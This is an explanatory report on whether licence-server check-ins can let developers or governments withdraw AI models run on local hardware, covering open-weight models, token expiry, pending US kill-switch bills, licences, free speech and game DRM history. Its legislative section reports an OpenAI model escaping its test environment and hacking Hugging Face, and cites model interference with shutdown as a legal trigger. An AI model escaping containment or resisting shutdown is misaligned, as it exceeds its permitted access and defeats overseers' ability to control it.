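# Check-in requirements for AI models run on local hardware: what they can and cannot enforce

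## What is a check-in requirement, and what does it need in order to work?

A check-in requirement is a rule that software must contact a server at set times to keep working. The server, called a licence server, confirms that the copy may run, and a copy that gets no confirmation stops. Engineers also call this phoning home. Software companies have used it for years, mostly to stop people running copies they have not paid for. For AI models, the appeal is that a developer or a government could withdraw a model after handing it out, because the model turned out to be dangerous or because one customer was misusing it.

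Whether a check-in requirement can work depends mostly on who controls the machine. The rule is almost redundant on a company's own servers. It is hard to enforce on a laptop whose owner does not want to comply, and if anyone can download the model, it is not obvious what would do the checking.

### Weights, runtimes and who holds them

Training a language model produces a very long list of numbers, its weights (or parameters). The weights do nothing until a separate program, the runtime, loads them into memory and does the arithmetic that turns a prompt into an answer. The weights and the runtime often come from different developers. For example, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, in August 2026. Meta's download page for a compressed version, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, lists more than half a dozen programs that can run it, most of them made by other companies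 or by volunteers.

A hosted model such as ChatGPT runs on its provider's servers, and users reach it over a network. *Local AI Governance* (Sokhansanj, 2025), a review of policy for models on personal hardware, says this lets the provider monitor use, enforce safety rules and set prices. The provider can also close accounts. A hosted model hardly needs a check-in requirement, since every prompt already passes through the provider's machines.

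A hospital or defence ministry that will not send its data off-site might want a closed model installed on its own hardware. This case most resembles ordinary licensed software. The developer knows who the customer is, has a contract, and can supply the weights in encrypted form with its own runtime. The weights stay secret from the public, but the customer owns the machine they run on.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. The developer does not know who has a copy. Hedlin (2026), who wants the US government to pay for better open-weight models, points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that developers cannot recall a downloaded model, so there is no "kill switch". Open-weight models can also run on rented data-centre servers, where the rental company knows at least something about its customers. Models run locally,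 on hardware the user controls, are the harder case.

### What people can run, and how far behind it is

Memory is the main limit on running a model at home, because the runtime has to keep all or most of the weights in memory. The usual remedy is quantization, which Sokhansanj describes as storing each weight with less precision, from 32 or 16 bits down to as few as 3. Muse Glimmer's 29.6 billion weights, for example, take up about 59 GB at 16 bits each, so the full version needs a workstation with 64 GB of graphics memory. The smallest version on Meta's page, at roughly 4 bits a weight, is a 16.8 GB file that fits in 24 GB. By Meta's own measurements, it loses only 1.0% on average across 15 benchmarks.

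That is small enough to run on a good laptop. On a MacBook with an M5 Max chip, the compressed model produces about 27 tokens (word fragments) a second, or 50 when a small second model drafts text for it to check. A desktop with one Nvidia RTX 5090, a gaming card, reaches 233. Neither machine needs a network connection to run the model once the file is on its disk.

The largest open-weight models need a server. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), the launch notes of a popular runtime, recommends eight Nvidia B300 or eight AMD MI355X chips for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. That is about one full server, which a company or a university department could own but a household probably would not. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters and is a further-trained version of K3. It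 should therefore run on much the same equipment.

Testers have looked especially closely at the cyber skills of open-weight models, where misuse is a pressing worry. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones in these skills by four to seven months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports two kinds of test behind this estimate. On 70 short tasks, in areas such as reverse engineering and cryptography, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was a little under seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it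 had fewer tests of that sort. Its internal tests had shown a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025.

Later estimates are fairly consistent with this. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) estimated that GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on a cyber index from the research group Epoch AI, matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) concluded that the gap had broadly held. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released in November, matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks.

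In July, British and American government testers gave Kimi K3, an open model, a score of 32.2%, while the top US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The test, described in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), supplies a software vulnerability and measures whether the model can build a complete attack from it. This widely reported gap can be consistent with a lag of only a few months, because closed models made an unusually large jump in cyber ability in April 2026. After a jump like that, a model a few months behind can score less than half as much.

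For general ability, the lag looks somewhat shorter. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long before 3 December a public closed model had first reached each open model's score. The result was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 for Amazon Ergo, the best American open model. The real lag may be longer. *how far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that still holds, Epoch AI's four months would be seven or eight. Closed developers also have unreleased models, which none of these comparisons can include.

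Models small enough to run on one graphics card trail by more. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated the lag at 6 to 12 months for a card costing under $2,500, and warned that it might really be longer because developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks. As a rough working assumption, then, someone with a server can run a model that matches the best closed models of about half a year ago, and someone with a good desktop can run one that matches those of about a year ago, without needing anyone's permission.

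### One check-in, step by step

Systems differ in their details, but a typical check-in goes like this:

1. The program sends the licence server a message that identifies the customer or device and the model it is about to run. It adds a fresh random number, so that nobody can pass off a recording of an old reply as a new one.
2. The server looks up the customer. If the permission still stands, it writes a licence token, a short statement such as "device 4417 may run this model until 20 December", and adds a digital signature.
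3. The program verifies the signature, then checks that the token names this device and that the expiry date has not passed.
4. If everything is in order, the program loads the weights and runs. If not, it refuses. It keeps a valid token on disk and needs no further contact until the token is close to running out.

The signature is the strong part. The server makes it with a private key that never leaves the server, and the program verifies it with a matching public key. Anyone may know the public key, since it cannot be used to make signatures. A user therefore cannot forge a token with a later date, and it does not matter whether the token arrives over the internet or on a memory stick.

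The rest of the procedure depends on things that cryptography does not supply. The device needs an identity that its owner cannot copy to other machines and a clock that the owner cannot set back. Most importantly, the code that verifies the token must be present and unmodified. However good the signature is, a program on the user's own machine checks it, and a user with full control of that machine can in principle change what the program does with the result.

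The designer must also decide what the program does when its token has expired and the server does not respond. The program can fail closed, which means it stops, or fail open, which means it keeps running, perhaps with a warning. Failing open spares honest customers an interruption when the server is down or a cable breaks. But it makes the requirement close to voluntary, because the program cannot distinguish a broken cable from one that somebody has unplugged. A common compromise is a grace period of a few days, which in effect just extends the token by those days for honest and dishonest users alike.

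### Why a permission that lapses is stronger than a stop signal

People who speak of a kill switch usually mean a signal that tells running software to stop. If the software is on someone else's machine, the owner can disconnect the machine or block the sender, and the software will keep running because no signal arrives.

With a lapsing permission, the model stops unless the permission is renewed. An owner who cuts the connection can keep using the model only until the current token expires, so the owner, rather than the authority, has to maintain contact. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) applies this principle to a proposed security processor for AI chips, which would block the chip unless its owner regularly installed a firmware update, for example every three months.

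A check-in requirement has this advantage over a stop signal only when a user blocks messages. A user who can alter the program to run without tokens can also make it ignore stop signals. A check-in requirement also means that a server failure shuts down paying customers, whereas the same failure would harm nobody under a stop signal.

The longer a token lasts, the longer a device can keep running after the server stops renewing tokens. Suppose that tokens last *T* days, each device renews only when its token expires, and the expiry dates are evenly spread. Once the server stops renewing, devices stop after *T*/2 days on average and *T* days at the latest. That is 7 days on average and 14 at most for a 14-day token, and 15 and 30 for a 30-day token.

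Longer tokens, however, make outages less disruptive. Under the same assumptions, and if programs fail closed, a 3-day outage stops every device whose token expires during it, which is 3 in 14 devices with the 14-day token but only 3 in 30 with the 30-day token. Renewing early also helps. If each device renews when *r* days remain, its token always has at least *r* days left, so an outage shorter than that stops no devices. But revocation becomes slower, because the remaining life now lies between *r* and *T* and averages (*T* + *r*)/2.

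| Token life | Device renews | Average time to stop after revocation | Longest time | Devices stopped by the end of a 3-day outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | at expiry | 7 days | 14 days | 21% |
| 30 days | at expiry | 15 days | 30 days | 10% |
| 90 days | at expiry | 45 days | 90 days | 3% |
| 14 days | with 7 days left | 10.5 days | 14 days | none |
| 30 days | with 15 days left | 22.5 days | 30 days | none |

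A device that renews its token early could stop as soon as the server refuses the renewal. But a refusal, like any other stop signal, has to reach the device, and an owner who expects one can keep the device offline. Only the expiry date is certain to apply. Even with the 14-day token, cutting off a device can take much longer than cutting off access to a hosted model, where the provider can close an account within minutes. Making the token much shorter requires a server that almost never fails.

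### Where the check can sit

All of this assumes that something on the machine performs the check, because the model file cannot. A file of the kind Meta offers for Muse Glimmer contains the weights, some labels that describe them and a template for laying out prompts. It is data, like a photograph, and does not contact anyone. Whether the file loads depends on the runtime, the program that runs the model. For example, versions of the runtime llama.cpp from before 10 August 2026 do not load Muse Glimmer because they do not recognise that type of model, but newer versions load the same file.

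Some releases include program code with the weights, and vLLM's launch command for Kimi K3 has an option that allows such code to run. A developer could put a check in that code. But the code is part of the runtime, and the weights are still numbers that other code can load.

That leaves the model, the hardware and the runtime. A developer can put the check in the model by training it to refuse to work without a valid token, or by locking the weights so that they give sensible answers only with a key. Training is the weaker choice on present evidence. AISI notes that anyone with the weights can often easily reverse the training that makes models decline harmful requests, and there is no clear reason why a trained demand for a token would be harder to remove. A lock works only if the user can't get the key or the unlocked weights. That is conceivable for a closed model on a customer's premises,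 but it conflicts with the purpose of an open-weight release, which is to give everyone usable weights.

A check in the hardware would apply whichever model or runtime the user chose, because the chip itself would need the permission. Petrie and colleagues list this as one use of their design, with a licence required for computations above some size, but it would work only on chips built with the mechanism.

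A check is easiest to add in the runtime, but with open weights it is also easiest to avoid there. A developer who supplies a closed model with its own runtime can at least make that runtime the only convenient way to use the model. Nobody can do this with an open-weight model. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) announced support for the model in transformers, llama.cpp, vLLM and other libraries on the day it was released. Anyone can read and rebuild the source code of llama.cpp, and existing copies would keep working even if the next version added a check. A check in one runtime affects only the people who keep using that runtime, and its developers will add one only if they want to or the law requires it.

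## Does any law or licence make local models check in?

No American or European law on AI models yet requires a locally run copy to contact a server, and nothing in the published text or summaries of the main bills in Congress would do so. The closest is the AI Kill Switch Act, a July 2026 bill that would require the largest AI companies to be able to stop their models, but its wording fits models that those companies host. A developer could make check-ins a condition of a model's licence, but most popular open-weight models come with no limits on use, and a developer who set some would rarely find out about a breach.

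### Whom the AI Kill Switch Act would bind

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the announcement, gives two recent events as reasons. An OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. The Commerce Department had also used export law to make Anthropic withdraw two models, because it had no law meant for the purpose.

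The bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), leaves the detailed rules to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Within 90 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to require every "covered entity" to keep the technical ability to do four things:

- stop inference, meaning the running of the model to produce answers
- terminate users' access
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use
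- shut the model down

After a serious incident, the Secretary could order a company to use any of these powers. Serious incidents include a model interfering with a lawful shutdown, and unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stand in the meantime. Fines run up to $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions.

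To be a covered entity, a company must operate the model, or a system that contains it, and offer the model to others "through a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism". Together with its affiliates, it must also have earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the model in the previous calendar year. The model must have been built with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices.

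Someone who runs a model on a laptop meets neither the second condition nor the third. A hospital that runs an open-weight model only for its own staff is also exempt, because it isn't offering the model to anyone else. A developer that only publishes weights is probably exempt too. A download is not much like an interface or a hosted service, where the provider keeps running the model, and the developer may earn nothing directly from weights it gives away.

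Many laptop-sized models would cost too little to train to be covered. Training a 30-billion-parameter model such as Muse Glimmer on, say, 30 trillion tokens takes about 5 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, using the usual estimate of six per parameter per token. At $2 to $3 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip, that would cost roughly $10 million. The figure could be much higher if the Secretary also counted the computing used for any larger model whose outputs the small one learned from.

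The bill would seem to cover a cloud company that earned $500 million from hosting somebody else's open-weight model, and that company would have to be able to stop its own service. The sponsors' announcement from Lieu's office refers to "covered developers", but the definition in the bill does not mention developers.

The Secretary would also have to update the definitions of "covered entity" and "covered technology" within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. One factor to consider is "the manner in which the model weights of such technology are made available". A Secretary might include publishers of weights because nobody can stop their models after release, or might exclude them because a duty to stop those models would be pointless. The updates could not extend the bill to home users, because the power to make them is subject to the bill's exemption for anyone who operates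 a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial purposes.

A bold redefinition would probably be challenged in court. In 2024, American courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, although a bill that expressly lets the Secretary define its terms would put the agency in a stronger position than most. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

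### A firm that hosts a model and also publishes its weights

The bill is hardest to apply to a company that both hosts a model and releases its weights. Such a case may soon arise. In August 2026 Meta was selling access to a hosted model, Muse Spark 1.1, and planning to release the weights of its successor. Suppose a company earns $500 million a year from hosting such a model, which plainly brings it under the bill, and anyone can also download the weights. Would the company have to be able to stop the downloaded copies?

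The bill's wording can be read two ways. The narrow reading is that the company must be able to stop whatever it runs itself. Several of the duties fit this reading because they make sense only for a host, such as suspending an account or preserving telemetry (the records that a running service collects). The wide reading is that the company must be able to stop the model wherever it runs. The bill refers to stopping inference of "a covered technology of such covered entity", without limiting this to the company's own servers. It also requires the company to notify users of an order only "to the extent practicable", but the shutdown duty has no such qualifier.

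On the wide reading, no company could comply after releasing a model's weights. It would have to keep the weights private, give up most of its hosting revenue, or attach something like a check-in to the release and hope that regulators accepted it, even though users could remove it. The maximum fine for ignoring the rule is $2 million a day, or $730 million a year, which is more than the revenue threshold for the bill to apply.

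The narrow reading seems more likely. If Congress wanted to stop large companies from publishing weights, it would presumably do so openly and not through a clause about shutdown capability. Under the narrow reading, a company that received an order would switch off its own service and confirm that it had done so, and government auditors would find it in compliance. Downloaded copies would keep running, including those on other companies' clouds. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complain that lawmakers who want kill switches have left it dangerously unclear what a switch would shut off, and this bill is unclear in that way.

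California's legislature had already addressed this problem in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". The final version limited this requirement to training and to models and derivatives "controlled by a developer", which excluded copies on other people's machines. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. A similar phrase in the AI Kill Switch Act would settle whether it covers such copies, but it would also make explicit that the switch does not work on published weights.

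### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

A shutdown order works well when the provider holds the only copy of a model, as the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic shows. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models worldwide.

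The two sides disagreed about whether this was necessary. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a way round Fable's safeguards that amounted to a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model. Anthropic said that the tester had found only a few minor software vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. The government did not publish the order's legal basis. Rozenshtein thinks it most likely relied on export controls, which let the department impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without public consultation.

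He also points out that export law fits weights better than it fits access to a hosted model. Someone can export weights, but it is far from clear that using a model over a network counts as an export. In January the House passed a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend the law to such use. The government still got its result because the weights had never left Anthropic's servers. If Anthropic had published them, the same letter could have closed its service and perhaps its download page, but every existing copy would have kept working.

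### Other bills and laws

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three broader bills that were before Congress in early December 2026. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for testing advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company could release an advanced model.
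- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, is the lightest of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, and models would have to meet federal standards before release. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

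Neither this comparison nor the sponsors' announcement of the SAFE AI Act mentions a requirement for local copies to check in. A summary can omit a clause, so this is weaker evidence than the full wording of the AI Kill Switch Act. But these bills are designed to regulate models before release, which for open weights is the last moment when a regulator deals with a single company holding a single copy. A regulator with the power to approve releases could refuse to let a developer publish weights. It could perhaps also make a check-in a condition of approval, although that would achieve little if users could remove it afterwards.

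The SAFE AI Act would also give the government an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Hashim and colleagues report that this power would take effect almost at once, while most of the bill would wait 18 months. The government could presumably use it to halt further downloads and hosted versions of an open-weight model, but copies already on people's disks would pose the same difficulty as they do for the Kill Switch Act.

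None of these bills is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached a vote of the full House. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

California, New York and Illinois have already enacted laws on the most powerful models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The duties fall on developers, who can meet them without any contact with the people who run their models.

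The European Union's AI Act comes closer to dealing with models after release. A provider of a model with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must keep assessing and reducing that risk and report serious incidents. Under Article 93, the European Commission can ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model. The Act contains no method for recalling a file that thousands of people have downloaded, and it does not require providers to build one in.

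The AI Act gives developers of less powerful models a mild reason not to add a check-in. It exempts them from some documentation duties if they release the model under a free and open-source licence, which must let people use, modify and distribute it. A licence that allowed use only while the model passed a server check would probably not qualify. Even with the exemption, developers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, according to *Unlocking the Weights*, a guide for businesses by the law firm Cooley.

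The Trump administration also runs a voluntary safety review of new models, which seems to leave out open-weight models. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) attributes the omission partly to lobbying by Nvidia and a new association of smaller technology companies. ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* describes an open letter from 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, urging the government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". OpenAI and Google signed within a day. The government has not published the review's rules, so the exclusion is not certain. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that outsiders do not know which models the review covers.

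MacCarthy wants to extend the review to open-weight models and ban any that fail. He argues that a ban could be enforced because most people get weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on a cloud from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. He compares the ban to gun control, which he thinks makes the public safer even though some people evade it.

This argument is fair for new copies and for the largest models, which need a server that few people own. It is much weaker for a model that fits on a desktop, because somebody who already has the file needs neither Hugging Face nor a cloud. A ban would make that copy illegal but wouldn't stop it from running. MacCarthy accepts that American law cannot easily reach companies and customers abroad, and he looks to cooperation with China to solve that problem.

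### What licences allow

Most open-weight developers have chosen licences that give up control. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026.

| Terms attached to the model | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive licence, mostly Apache 2.0 or MIT | 307 | 61.4% |
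| Custom licence that includes a use policy, such as Meta's Llama licence | 89 | 17.8% |
| Google's Gemma terms, with a separate use policy | 17 | 3.4% |
| Other licences with some restrictions | 12 | 2.4% |
| No explicit licence | 75 | 15.0% |

A permissive licence lets anyone use, change and pass on the model for almost any purpose, usually on condition that they keep the copyright notice. Apache 2.0, which covers 223 of the 500 models, makes its copyright grant "perpetual" and "irrevocable". A check-in is meant to let somebody withdraw permission later, which the developer has promised not to do under Apache 2.0. The developer could put a check-in and a stricter licence on the next version, but people could keep using the old version on the old terms.

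Custom licences restrict more. Cooley lists limits on commercial use, volume of use and using a model to train a competing one, as well as bans on particular purposes and requirements to display the developer's brand. Neither Cooley nor Chae and colleagues mention a licence for open weights that requires the user to check in. Nothing obvious would stop a developer from writing one, but it is unclear whether anybody would have to obey it.

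A licence of this kind relies on copyright, and Chae and colleagues think model weights are unlikely to qualify, because copyright requires a human author and a training process produces the weights. Courts have not settled the question. If weights are not protected, the developer has to show that the user agreed to a contract. American courts have tended to doubt that terms behind a link bind people who had no reason to notice the link. A developer can require people to click "I agree" before downloading, but someone who later gets the file from a friend or another website may never see that page.

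A model's original licence terms can get lost when people fine-tune it, merge it with other models or train new ones on its outputs. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, releases some small models that it made by further training other companies' models. These are covered by both the MIT licence and the terms of the underlying model, so users have to read both to find out what is allowed.

Even a valid condition is of little use if the developer cannot detect a breach. The provider of a hosted model can check its own records, but Chae and colleagues note that developers often have no practical way to monitor what people do with a local one. They might notice an altered copy on Hugging Face or a commercial product recognisably built on their model, or hear from a disgruntled employee. They would see no sign of someone running the model privately and ignoring a check-in clause. If a user stopped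 checking in, that would not prove a breach either, since they may have deleted the file.

Chae and colleagues accept that enforcement is difficult and suggest relying less on lawsuits. Sites could make users acknowledge the terms before downloading, let the community report violations, and remove models that people repeatedly misuse. These measures could raise compliance among companies with a reputation to protect. Removing a model also makes new copies harder to find, but it doesn't affect copies people already have.

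Licences work better for a closed model installed on a customer's premises. The contract can require check-ins, allow inspections and set damages for tampering. Laws against breaking digital locks may also help. A customer such as a hospital has good reasons to honour the contract even if it could break the lock.

### Would a check-in rule violate free speech?

If Congress required check-ins for published weights, the rule would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. American courts distrust few restrictions more than a duty to get permission before publishing, so much of the outcome would depend on whether publishing weights counts as speech.

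Paradis (2024), writing in Lawfare, argues that language models have a strong claim to First Amendment protection. He describes them as models of human expression and regards them as a form of "pure speech", though he admits that this is contestable. If he is right, laws that restrict them would have to pass strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling reason for the law and to draw it narrowly to fit that reason. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, also argues for protection, on the grounds that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source and that developers make protected editorial choices when they select training data and set a model's guardrails.

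The main reply is that weights do not communicate anything to a reader. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, contrasts weights, which mainly serve as instructions to a machine, with source code, which programmers read and use to explain ideas to one another. Courts have protected source code partly because programmers use it this way. The policy paper *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

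The reply is strong for the file, since nobody learns anything by reading 30 billion numbers. It answers Barthold less completely, because Barthold's argument rests on what the user gets out of the model. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a chatbot's outputs are not well understood as messages from one human to another, since the developer did not choose them and may disagree with them. But it does not deny that weights and outputs have some First Amendment dimension, or that a law regulating them could be unconstitutional.

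A check-in rule would be more exposed to Barthold's argument than an ordinary safety standard. A standard applies once, to the developer, while a check-in determines every few weeks whether a particular person may keep using a source of information at home. If the government ran the server or told its operator whom to refuse, that person could object even if weights are not speech, somewhat as a reader could object to a library card that officials could cancel at will. A rule that refused tokens only for narrow, published reasons, with a quick appeal to a judge, would be much easier to defend. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building protections into any licensing system for weights while the legal question stays open.

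## How have online checks fared in games and other software?

Game publishers have spent more than twenty years putting online checks on machines they don't control, often against people who break them for fun. Pirates have eventually removed most checks that ran entirely on the player's machine, sometimes within days, but research on game sales suggests that even a few weeks of protection can be worth a lot to the seller. Games that leave essential work to a server have resisted piracy for much longer. Online checks have also subjected paying customers to outages and closures.

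Online checks are a form of digital rights management (DRM), technical locks that control how a buyer may use software or media. The four main designs differ in how often the program must contact its server.

| Design | When the program needs the server | If the server closes for good |
|---|---|---|
| One-time activation | At installation, or after a big change to the machine | Installed copies keep working, but new installations fail |
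| Periodic renewal | Every few days, weeks or months | Each copy stops when its token expires |
| Constant connection | The whole time it is running | Every copy stops at once |
| Essential parts on the server | Whenever it uses those parts | Those parts are gone unless somebody rebuilds them |

### Checking once

Microsoft brought one-time activation to a mass audience with Windows XP in October 2001. Large companies did not want to activate thousands of machines one by one, so Microsoft gave them a version that needed no activation. Pirates spread a copy of that version online, with a working key, weeks before the release. Microsoft could not switch those copies off, but it blocked its first big package of updates on any that used the leaked key, which gave some of their users a reason to buy.

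Sony's PlayStation consoles also check a purchase once, although early reports in April 2026 suggested a stricter requirement. VGC's *PlayStation has seemingly added a 30-day DRM check to all newly purchased* described a timer on new digital games that appeared to require an online check every 30 days. When one tester simulated the end of the 30 days, two newly bought games would not start, but an older purchase and a game on disc still ran.

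Sony has said that a PS4 or PS5 game needs one online check after purchase and none after that, according to Santra (2026), in *Sony Reportedly Clears Up PS4 and PS5 License Confusion*. Players' tests suggest that a new purchase comes with a 30-day licence, which the console replaces with a permanent one once the 14-day refund period is over. The temporary licence is probably meant to stop people from getting a refund and keeping the game.

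The best-documented game lock is Denuvo, made by the Austrian company Denuvo. Publishers add it to a finished game to tie activation to the buyer's PC and make the game's code very hard to alter. Tech4Gamers' *2K Adds Mandatory 14-Day Checks To PC Games Following Denuvo Cracks* reports that, until this year, players needed a new activation token only after significant changes to their system.

The anti-piracy software Denuvo arrived in 2014 and did well at first. In early 2016 the head of a Chinese piracy group predicted that there might be no free copies of new games within two years. A year later somebody cracked *Resident Evil 7* (made a copy that runs without permission) five days after its release. In the early 2020s, though, hardly anyone could crack Denuvo, and some games stayed protected for a year or more. Techdirt's *With Denuvo Completely Defeated, 2K Turns To Annoying Online Check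 In Requirement* (2026), a blog post openly hostile to DRM, describes a steadier decline than this, from months of protection to weeks, then days, then almost none.

Denuvo's copy protection held for some games until late 2025, when pirates developed a new kind of bypass that they could apply to one game after another. On 27 April 2026, a community list of Denuvo games that nobody had cracked or bypassed reached zero. The list leaves out games that need a server connection, so it does not show how well those have held up.

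### Checking every few weeks

The publisher 2K responded by requiring periodic online checks. In the same week, VGC's *As hackers say they've cracked Denuvo DRM, 2K and Denuvo reportedly add* relayed a report that *NBA 2K25*, *NBA 2K26* and *Marvel's Midnight Suns* now used a token that expired after 14 days. The game would then not load until the player went online to get a new one. Someone who had not played for two weeks and then took a handheld console on a trip might find that the game didn't work. Techdirt objected most to 2K changing the terms after people had already paid.

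VGC relayed a claim that the existing bypass could not possibly beat the new check, because the game needed a fresh token from Denuvo's real servers. Techdirt, however, had "no doubt" that the same people would defeat it. The claim VGC relayed is plausible for the existing bypass but too strong for bypasses in general, because the game that examines the token still runs on the player's PC.

It is hard to establish whether the check has held since then, but 2K's later decisions do not suggest much faith in it. PlayGround.ru's *Irdeto теряет клиентов* reported that *NBA 2K27* came out in August without Denuvo, the first in the series to do so for several years. According to the game's page on Steam, the largest shop for PC games, installation needs a one-time connection, three modes then work offline, and everything else needs the internet. The page lists no recurring check for the offline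 modes. In October 2K's parent company also removed Denuvo from a golf game, according to PlayGround.ru's *Take-Two удалила защиту Denuvo из PGA TOUR 2K25*. None of this proves that anyone broke the 14-day check. 2K may have tired of the fees or the complaints, or decided that its sports games make most of their money online anyway.

Periodic renewal has a longer history in business software. Adobe moved Photoshop and its other design programs to subscriptions in 2013. The programs try to confirm the subscription about once a month, and annual subscribers can work offline for up to 99 days. Pirates had a working copy of the new Photoshop within days of its release. Adobe's business still grew greatly afterwards, presumably because design firms and other companies would rather pay than risk a lawsuit or an infected file. When Adobe's sign-in service failed for about a day in May 2014, most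 people with installed programs could keep working because of the long offline allowance.

Microsoft offers large organisations a version of this that would suit a hospital running a closed AI model. The organisation keeps a licence server on its own network, and each Windows machine tries to renew its licence with that server every 7 days. Each renewal lasts 180 days. A machine therefore has between 173 and 180 days left when an outage begins, and would keep running through an outage of several months. A machine that loses its permission also keeps running, for about 176 days on average. That delay is acceptable for collecting licence fees but would be very slow for withdrawing a dangerous model.

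Expiry dates can also lock out paying customers without any server failing. In August 2008 VMware, whose software lets one physical server do the work of several, shipped an update that still contained an expiry date from its test version. When the date arrived, customers around the world, all of whom had paid, could not start their virtual machines, although those already running were unaffected. VMware released a fix within about a day.

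Buyers sometimes reject a check before it takes effect. In June 2013 Microsoft announced that its Xbox One console would have to connect to the internet every 24 hours to keep playing games. After two weeks of protest, Microsoft dropped the plan and required only a single connection during set-up.

### Staying connected

Around 2010 several publishers went further and required a connection for as long as the game was running. Ubisoft did this with the PC versions of *Assassin's Creed II* and *Silent Hunter 5* in March 2010. Within days an attack overloaded its servers, and for most of a Sunday afternoon and evening some buyers, about 5% according to Ubisoft, could not start a single-player game. Pirates took roughly six weeks to produce a full working copy of *Assassin's Creed II* that server outages did not affect. Ubisoft said it went back to one-time activation in mid-2011.

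Electronic Arts released *SimCity* in March 2013 without an offline mode. The servers could not handle the number of players, and many buyers were locked out or lost their cities during the first week or so. The developers switched off some features to reduce the load, Amazon briefly stopped selling the download, and Electronic Arts gave buyers a free game as an apology. The developers said an offline version would take a great deal of engineering because the servers did a significant part of the game's calculations. A player soon showed that the city simulation could run without the servers, and the developers added an offline mode a year later.

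*SimCity* is a reason to be wary of such claims. A constant connection protects a program only if the server supplies something that the local copy lacks, because otherwise somebody can remove the connection check.

### Keeping part of the program on the server

Blizzard's *Diablo III*, released in May 2012, ran much of the game on a server, which controlled what monsters did and what treasure they dropped. Pirates who copied the files got only part of the game, and they had no complete version during the months when it sold best. But millions of buyers tried to log in on the first day, and many saw only an error message, even if they wanted to play alone. Blizzard later released console versions that could run offline, so requiring a connection was at least partly a choice.

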